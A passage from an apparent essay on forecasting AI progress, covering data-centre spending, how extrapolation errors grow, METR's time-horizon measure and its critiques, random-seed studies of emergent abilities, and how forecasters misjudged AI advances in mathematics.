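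Bank of America expects slower growth. It forecasts that spending on data centres will rise about 45% a year, from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028 (EconoTimes, *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028*). If chips keep their share of that spending and continue to improve at the same rate, the computing power sold would grow about 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Sustaining 2.5-fold growth until 2031 would require spending about $13 trillion in that year alone, more than a tenth of the world's present annual output.

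Political decisions can take effect faster than shortages or changes in investment. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a government or a group of companies could pause large training runs at short notice. The effect depends on the quantity being forecast. An export ban may change where chips go without much changing the world total. A pause would immediately stop training compute from growing, but the chips could still be used to serve customers.

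### How revenue forecasts have fared

Revenue can change much faster than data centre capacity, because many customers can start or stop paying for AI within a month. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

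*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

These few forecasts come from a single boom, so they can't show how large such errors usually are. They do show that revenue can reach a level at least five months before good forecasters expected. Such a surprise affects computing power later, because higher revenue in 2026 helps pay for data centres that open in 2028. A forecaster can therefore often see a change in spending before it changes the supply of computing power.

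### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly errors grow when a technological trend is extrapolated. They took the logarithm of a technology's cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line, and treated it as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The standard deviation of these shocks, which measures their typical size, is the technology's yearly volatility, K. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the model predicts progress at the usual rate from the new, worse position.

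To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the past m years and carry it forward. The error has two sources. The first is the τ shocks still to come. Each has a variance of K², so together they contribute K²τ. The second is the estimate of the drift. It is an average over m years that had shocks of their own, so its variance is K²/m. Over τ years the mistake grows τ-fold and its variance τ²-fold, which gives K²τ²/m. Adding the two gives

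variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For forecasts much shorter than the record, future shocks cause most of the error, which grows with the square root of time. Once the forecast horizon τ exceeds the record length m, the error in the estimated drift matters more, and the total error grows almost in proportion to time. Estimating K from the same short record makes the errors somewhat larger, multiplying the squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). These errors grow much more slowly than errors in weather forecasts, which double repeatedly, but they are errors in a logarithm, so the quantity itself can still be wrong by a large factor.

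Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. From each possible past date, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast's length much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction and so cancel out less than independent shocks would. A version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well. Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they tested in detail.

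The method gives probabilities as well as a central forecast. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar modules to estimate a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The test may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no clear improvement over their full records, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. Basing forecasts on production instead of time does not easily improve them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolation over time with Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

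### Two, five and ten years ahead

Farmer and Lafond's data give only weak support for applying the formula to training compute. They studied costs and prices, mostly of chemicals, whereas training compute is a quantity that companies choose to buy. Training compute has also grown much faster than anything in their data improved. The fastest-improving technology they studied, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3-fold a year.

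The result depends heavily on K. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies are more volatile, and their fitted line would give a K of about 1.24 for fivefold annual growth. The 90% range after only two years would then run from a fifth of today's training compute to 2,800 times today's, so the forecast would be almost useless. But this extends the line to nearly twice the fastest rate in their data, and the record since 2020 looks steadier. In the model, Epoch AI's interval of four- to sixfold annual growth over about six years corresponds to a K of about 0.3, similar to the values for transistors (0.24), hard disks (0.32) and memory chips (0.38).

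The table uses K = 0.3 and m = 6, and doubles the variance, as the test on past technologies suggests. For two years ahead, the variance is 2 × 0.3² × (2 + 4/6) = 0.48, and its square root is 0.69. A 90% range extends 1.645 × 0.69 = 1.14 on each side of the central forecast. These values are logarithms, so the range runs from the central forecast divided by e^1.14, or about 3.1, to the central forecast multiplied by 3.1.

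| Years ahead | Central forecast (today = 1) | 90% range | Cost of a run that costs $1 billion today, on the central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 8 to 78 | $12 billion |
| 5 | 3,125 | 380 to 26,000 | $525 billion |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 270,000 to 360 million | $276 trillion |

The last column assumes that training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year. Two years ahead, the costs are affordable and the range is wide, but a forecaster can narrow the range by counting chips and construction sites. In January 2028, for example, Hyperion should have about 2.5 times the computing power of Colossus 2, while the trend in training compute implies six- or sevenfold growth by then. Developers can keep to the trend only by using existing chips more fully, training for longer or linking several sites.

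Five years ahead, money becomes the main constraint. A single training run would cost about half the world's current annual spending on data centres at the centre of the range, and about $64 billion at the bottom, which is more plausible. The forecast still gives a rough order of magnitude, but only if investors keep paying, and the lower half of the range deserves more weight than the formula gives it.

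The formula fails at ten years. Its central forecast for the cost of one run is more than twice the world's annual output, and even the bottom of the range is about $7.5 trillion. Growth must slow well before then unless AI has made the economy vastly larger or computing far cheaper. The formula cannot predict this slowdown because it assumes that the drift stays the same. This is a structural error, meaning that it comes from the form of the model and no choice of K or m would remove it.

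Forecasts of the total supply of chips and data-centre power are most informative for the next two or three years. Forecasts of training compute can give an order of magnitude for about five years if funding continues. Revenue is hard to forecast even one year ahead.

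## How well do trends in AI capability extrapolate?

A developer that knows how much computing power it will use to train a model can forecast quite accurately how well the model will predict text. Nobody has a comparable formula for forecasting what the model will be able to do, so forecasters measure abilities directly and extend the trend.

### From computing power to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its prediction error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this scaling law:

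L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the prediction error, N the number of weights in the model, and D the number of tokens in its training data. The first term is the error that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of data grows. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can work out the best way to split it between a larger model and more data.

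DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives an error of 1.94 under the formula. A model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, would need 100 times the computing power and have an error of 1.81. This is a prediction of the second kind, since it gives the effect of more computing power without forecasting whether anyone will buy it.

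An error of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and an error of 1.81 means about 16%. Nobody could tell from these two numbers whether the larger model can find a bug that the smaller one misses, because the error is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with any particular ability. Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish the task 5% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish it 61% of the time.

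Developers also train a model further after it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers then add tools, such as a web browser, and let the model reason for longer before it answers. The formula does not account for these steps, so two models with the same prediction error can differ greatly in what they can do.

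### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them with people using a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be only minutes on a task that takes a person five hours.

METR calculates it in five steps.

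1. It assembles tasks, mostly in software, whose results a computer can check. The original set had 170: 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 from a collection called HCAST that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven AI research tasks that take at least eight hours.

2. It pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. If nobody succeeds, it estimates the length.

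3. It runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

4. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success, P, to the task's length, t: P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b). The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

5. It plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

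Suppose a model has a horizon h of five hours and b is 0.86. Its chance of completing a one-hour task is then 80%, and its chance of completing a 40-hour task is 14%. Because h and b determine the whole curve, the 80% time horizon is calculated from them rather than measured separately. METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at long tasks it usually fails, because the improvement flattens the fitted curve.

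### A faster trend since 2024

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, although METR noted that doubling might have sped up to every four months in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. METR's method gave a doubling time of about four months with a revised set of tasks in early 2026.

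The latest estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months, which implies roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a doubling time of seven months. It comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November. They find that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

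This makes it possible to test the extrapolations of early 2025. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a doubling every seven months would have given about 7 hours in November 2026. The actual figure is almost four times that. The tentative estimate of a doubling every four months would have given 32 hours, which is much closer. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks between those dates, but the long-run seven-month trend clearly gave the worse forecast.

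Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the change of pace using four measures of capability: METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI describes as a single scale that combines many benchmarks; a combination of several mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Combining tests is difficult because some are harder than others and few models have taken all of them. For the mathematics index, Epoch AI assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This puts models that took different tests on one scale, provided that enough other models took overlapping sets of tests.

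Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier data for each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each curve predicted the following months. It found strong evidence of acceleration on every measure except WeirdML. The best forecasts overall came from using two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

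The pattern that had held for years gave way to a steeper one. Epoch AI can't attribute the change to a single cause, because within a few months developers introduced reasoning models, used much more reinforcement learning and gave models more computing power when answering questions. The new rate is uncertain because several curves that bend upwards also predicted well. All three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

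The ECI has since risen faster again. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leading model would have scored about 168 in November 2026, but Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 that month, about five months ahead of the trend. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's own version of the index has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before.

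The new trend could end as the old one did. Reinforcement learning used little computing power at first, so developers could increase that amount many times without building much new capacity. Once it uses a large share of their chips, it can grow only about as fast as the total supply. That is a reason to expect progress to slow, but AI's growing role in AI research is a reason to expect it to speed up. Even people watching for a change had trouble predicting when it would come. Greenblatt thought growth in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but then found that progress was only about 50% faster than its historical rate.

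### Errors in the slope and in the level

A forecast of time horizons requires a starting level and a doubling time, and the doubling time is more reliable. If every human completion time in METR's data were double the correct value, the true horizons would be half the published ones, but the doubling time would be the same.

METR's calculation treats the human times as exact, although many come from a handful of attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, carrying the uncertainty in those times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour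 horizon could really be 12 or 62 hours.

The slope of METR's graph is reliable only if the errors in its task lengths are similar for short and long tasks. Nathan Witkin doubts this in *Against the METR graph*. He objects that METR recruited its test-takers mainly through employees' professional contacts, used about three successful attempts per task, and paid people by the hour, which rewarded slow work despite bonuses for speed. Most of the test-takers also lacked experience with the task they were given. When METR gave problems from its own software to outsiders and to the software's maintainers, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin argues that expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, the long tasks are much shorter than METR estimates, and horizons have grown more slowly than the graph shows.

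Suppose, for illustration, that METR's times are correct for one-minute tasks but increasingly too long for longer ones, with the error growing as a power of the task's length until it reaches a factor of 18 at 27 hours. The longest horizon would then be about an hour and a half instead of 27 hours, but the doubling time would rise only from 3.6 months to 5.9, because the error builds up over more than ten doublings. Witkin's objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that models can do 27 hours of expert work, but weakens the claim that their horizons are growing exponentially much less.

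A bias in the other direction may make the published doubling time too long. If METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest.

Another problem is that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard the tasks were for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This difference may have made progress look faster than it was while the best models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range. It can't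 explain the rapid growth since March 2025, because the best horizon was already about an hour by then.

Measurement also becomes less certain as models approach the limit of a task set. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its model, which lowered its estimates of recent time horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. The November update added longer tasks, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates.

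### Do the tasks represent real work?

METR lists several ways its tasks differ from ordinary jobs. A computer scores them, they involve no cooperation or competition with others, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the environment changes little unless the model changes it. METR rated its tasks for such "messiness", and in its original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. He also estimates that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks could have leaked into training data, and that about a third have published solutions.

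METR's main reply is that the trend does not depend on which tasks are selected. It found similar, though noisier, trends in various subsets of its own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Each result was noisy, but together they pointed to a similar trend. This is some evidence against the view that only software ability grows exponentially, though most of these tests have answers that are easy to check.

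The November update included a few tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate the best recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two ratings can't establish a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to measure.

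Results on real work suggest a large gap between models' benchmark scores and their performance on the job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimated the 80% time horizon on that work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Estimates for the same models on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

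Naam obtained the METR-scale figures by converting ECI scores, so they are not METR's own measurements. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete, for example because a necessary file is missing. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. These two points could explain much of the gap. They are weaker explanations for the slow growth of the in-house horizon, unless the share of impossible tasks was rising. However, four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend.

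A forecaster can therefore extend METR's trend with some confidence only for tasks like METR's. Forecasting when a model will do a month of ordinary office work also requires estimating how far AI performance on ordinary work lags behind performance on METR's tasks, and whether that lag is growing.

### From a trend to a date

If horizons double every d months, the best model's horizon will grow from 27 hours to H hours in d × log₂(H/27) months. The table compares the latest doubling time with the seven months METR first reported.

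| Horizon to reach | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

Counting from November 2026, models would reach a working month around late summer 2027 on the faster trend and in spring 2028 on the slower one.

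An error in the starting level shifts all these dates by the same amount. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. That is longer than the forecast time to reach the working week, so the best models may already have passed it. For the working year, the doubling time matters far more than the starting level, because any error in it is multiplied by 6.2.

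The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, as in the earlier example, reaching the same task length at 80% takes another 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the faster rate. That estimate may be wrong, since *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the error in METR's 80% horizons at about a factor of ten, which is equivalent to about a year of growth at that rate.

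All of these dates are based on a straight-line trend on a logarithmic scale. The same analysis fitted four different curves to METR's data and found that they matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts. The choice of curve therefore introduces structural error that more precise measurement of past models would do little to remove. This choice matters least for the nearest targets, where the curves have had little time to diverge.

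### A forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published a forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026 and explains how she made it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and 20% of more than about 40.

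By 5 March, Cotra thought her guess for the end of the year was much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But METR had 19 tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

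The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January median and far below her March guess. To pass 100 hours by the end of December, models would need almost two doublings in six weeks, which would take nearly seven months at the current rate. This doesn't settle which forecast was better, because she was forecasting performance on tasks like those in METR's older set, and the 27-hour figure comes from the new set. It does show how much a noisy starting point affects a forecast. Someone who started from the 12-hour figure in February and correctly guessed a doubling time of 3.6 months would have expected about 68 hours by November, 2.5 times the published figure.

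Cotra also questioned whether the measure will keep its meaning as horizons lengthen. Several people can't easily share a one-hour job such as fixing a single fault, because each step depends on the one before, but a project that would take one person several months usually has parts that different people can do at the same time. If AI systems could divide up projects and keep good enough records, a horizon of about 80 hours might be enough for projects of any size. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months, but thinks it could work for many software projects. In that case, models could complete months of work well before the trend line reaches that horizon.

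## Can the date of a particular ability be forecast?

Even with a perfect forecast of AI's overall progress, we would not know when a particular ability will appear, because nobody knows in advance how capable a model must be to have it. Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising from 174 by exactly 14 points a year, and we know only that writing a good novel takes a score between 180 and 200. The first good novel could then arrive anywhere from five to 22 months from now.

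In an index that combines many abilities, those that arrive earlier than expected partly offset those that arrive later. A forecast for a single ability has no such offset, and the ability may appear abruptly.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A language model's prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on some tests stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called abilities that appear this way emergent. On this view, a model can learn certain concepts only once it is large enough, and results from smaller models are of little use in predicting when that will happen.

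Schaeffer and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of the jumps. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 0.1%, while one at 80% scores 11% and one at 95% scores 60%. The score can therefore jump even if accuracy per digit rises steadily. Users who need the whole answer still experience a jump, but a forecaster who tracks accuracy per digit can anticipate it.

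This does not explain every case. By Schaeffer's own count, improvement remained abrupt on 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of the jumps are due to chance. Researchers usually plot a single training run at each model size, so their graphs can't show how much the result depends on chance.

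### Training the same network hundreds of times

To measure the effect of luck, Zhao and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same kind of data many times, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They used 200 seeds at each size for an addition task and 250 for a counting task, and varied the number of layers and their width separately.

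In the addition task, networks were trained on numbers up to 35 digits long and then tested on 40-digit numbers. In the counting task, they were trained on sequences up to length 30 and tested on sequences of length 60. A network could do well on the longer problems only if it had learned a procedure that works at any length.

At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that had learned such a procedure and one that had not. Every one-layer network failed to count to the longer length, however wide it was, despite near-perfect scores on the lengths it was trained on. With two layers, at the width the researchers used when varying depth, about three quarters of the networks succeeded.

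A researcher who trained one network at each size would therefore get a graph whose shape depended on the random seeds. The ability would seem to emerge suddenly if a small network came from the failing cluster and the next size up came from the successful one, while progress would look smooth if both came from the same cluster. The team found seeds that produced each kind of graph.

In the addition task, the most common result jumped at a certain size, but the average across all the seeds rose more smoothly. The share of networks that reached at least 20% accuracy also rose gradually, except that successful networks appeared abruptly when the number of layers went from two to three. The researchers interpret this jump as marking the minimum size for the task, which is well below the size at which most runs succeed. If they are right, there is a real threshold, but networks that cross it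 won't always acquire the ability.

Over one range of widths in the counting task, average accuracy fell as networks grew, because fewer of them learned the procedure. Accuracy kept rising among those that did learn it.

All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the clusters. When the researchers instead used a continuous measure, each network's worst error on any single token of the answer, the addition networks still formed two groups.

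The team then moved closer to a real language model by taking the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and resetting its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They retrained it on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using 80 different random resets for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored almost nothing because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the scores split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Above 20%, all the models scored roughly 25% or better. A version with 1.5 billion weights did so reliably with only 10% MMLU.

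The 80 models' errors on their training text formed a single smooth cluster, so models with similar scores on this usual measure of progress differed in whether they had the ability.

These experiments are the closest AI research has come to weather services' practice of running a forecast many times from slightly different starts. They have an advantage over weather forecasts because each run is a real network rather than a simulation, so simulator errors cannot distort the result. They support a forecast such as "about three quarters of two-layer networks will learn to count", but not a forecast for one particular network.

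### How far this carries over to frontier models

Nobody can repeat a frontier training run hundreds of times, so the spread of possible results at that scale is unknown. The largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion weights, and the researchers randomised only part of it. The split on MMLU also came mostly from the format of the answers, which a developer could fix with a little more training.

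Developers also test a model during training, repeat the later, less compute-intensive stages, and correct weaknesses they find. A released model is therefore probably more likely to have a given ability than a model from a single training run without these interventions.

Larger models succeeded more reliably in most of the experiments, which suggests that luck matters most near the scale at which an ability first becomes possible. Forecasters who want to know the date of a first success are asking about that scale. But size did not always remove the uncertainty. In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler wrong one. Most six-layer networks learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences that distinguished the two rules, but some learned the wrong rule and scored zero.

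Competition between developers also makes the date of the first success easier to forecast than the date of any one company's success, though the difference is smaller if the developers all use similar data and methods.

### How forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It asked 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others subject experts, 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The outcomes of 38 questions were known by mid-2025, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the forecasts.

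Four of the outcomes concerned AI's performance on tests. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

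The same general advance in language models led to all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, their joint probability would have been about one in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 based on the experts'.

The participants did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not clearly beat the trend. (Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which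 suited simple rules.)

A newer panel made similar mistakes about AI over a much shorter period. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has published his answers. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, and 97% in 2030. The best model reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. He was more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests, so the typical panellist was further off.

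Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he assumed a rate between the old and new ones. He also treated a rise in score from 2% to 4% as trivial, when it was as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

His second point is clearer in terms of odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. If a model's odds grow at a constant rate, its score rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Going from 2% to 40% then takes slightly longer than going from 40% to 94%. The top FrontierMath score rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, so the odds doubled roughly every two months. At that rate, a forecaster whose timing was eight months too late would have predicted 49% for September 2026 instead of 94%. A modest error in timing can therefore produce a large error in the predicted score.

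### The surprise in mathematics

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations settled one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart (The Washington Post, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). In July AI resolved the 1939 Jacobian conjecture (Fortune, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous problem in mathematics, found with Anthropic's model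 Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified every step with several checking programs.

The survey's median is a less direct prediction than it seems. In earlier rounds, each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability, and analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers before combining the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgment. Suppose a forecaster's median is 30 years away, and she thinks the yearly chance of the solution stays constant until it arrives. She then gives it a 4.5% chance of arriving in the first two years, so one early success does not prove that her forecast was unreasonable.

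But nearly everyone whose forecast is on record erred in the same direction.

- Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.
- The median member of the expert panel gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 60% by 2040, and the panel's question counted substantial help from AI as well as a full solution.
- The mathematician Daniel Litt bet in March 2025 that AI had only a 25% chance of writing papers at the level of the best mathematicians by 2030. A year later he expected to lose, New Scientist (2026) reports.
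- Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035 as late as June 2026. Only 17 people had answered, and the question requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so it may stay open for some time.

Some optimists came closer. The founders of Harmonic, which builds AI for mathematics, suggested that people and AI together might solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2028 and the Riemann hypothesis by 2029, according to *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*. Both happened in 2026. This doesn't show that the founders had a better method, because they have a commercial reason to be optimistic and, among many forecasts, a few will come close by luck.

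The strongest sign that the surprise was predictable and people misjudged it is that success did not depend on one lucky proof. Several systems solved many different problems within months, after more than a year of fast progress on problems with known answers. Some respondents may also have had one particular problem in mind, when solving any of several would have counted. If each of six famous problems has an independent 5% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance that at least one is solved is 26%.

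The threshold was also uncertain. Nobody could tell how much harder an open problem is than a FrontierMath problem, because we can't measure the difficulty of a proof that nobody has found. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. This uncertainty was reasonable, but it should widen a forecast in both directions, and it gives no reason to put the most likely date decades away.

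The exact month was much harder to foresee. In August 2026 The Decoder said the remaining Millennium Prize problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people, and noted that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, had failed to solve them. OpenAI's Noam Brown thought more computing power might change this. The Navier–Stokes proof came a few weeks later. It depended on both the model's ability and OpenAI's decision to pursue a rumour at great expense.

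The survey's median therefore looks like a misjudgment. By the end of 2025, when models were solving 40% of FrontierMath, a forecaster had good reason to assign a substantial probability to a solution within a few years. A low probability for 2026 was easier to defend in December 2024, before most of the faster progress was visible.

People can disagree about whether a forecast came true, even after the event. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In the summer she decided she had been wrong, but she writes in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the matter was more ambiguous on closer inspection. A forecast of a date needs to define success clearly enough to settle how much human help is allowed and who has to accept the result.

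### What, whether and when

Someone forecasting a scientific advance can predict which method will produce it, whether it will happen by a given date, or when it will happen. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares how well six AI models make these forecasts. Its test, CUSP, covers 4,760 advances in eight disciplines, published between January 2024 and March 2026. The main results for each model count only advances that came after its training data ended.

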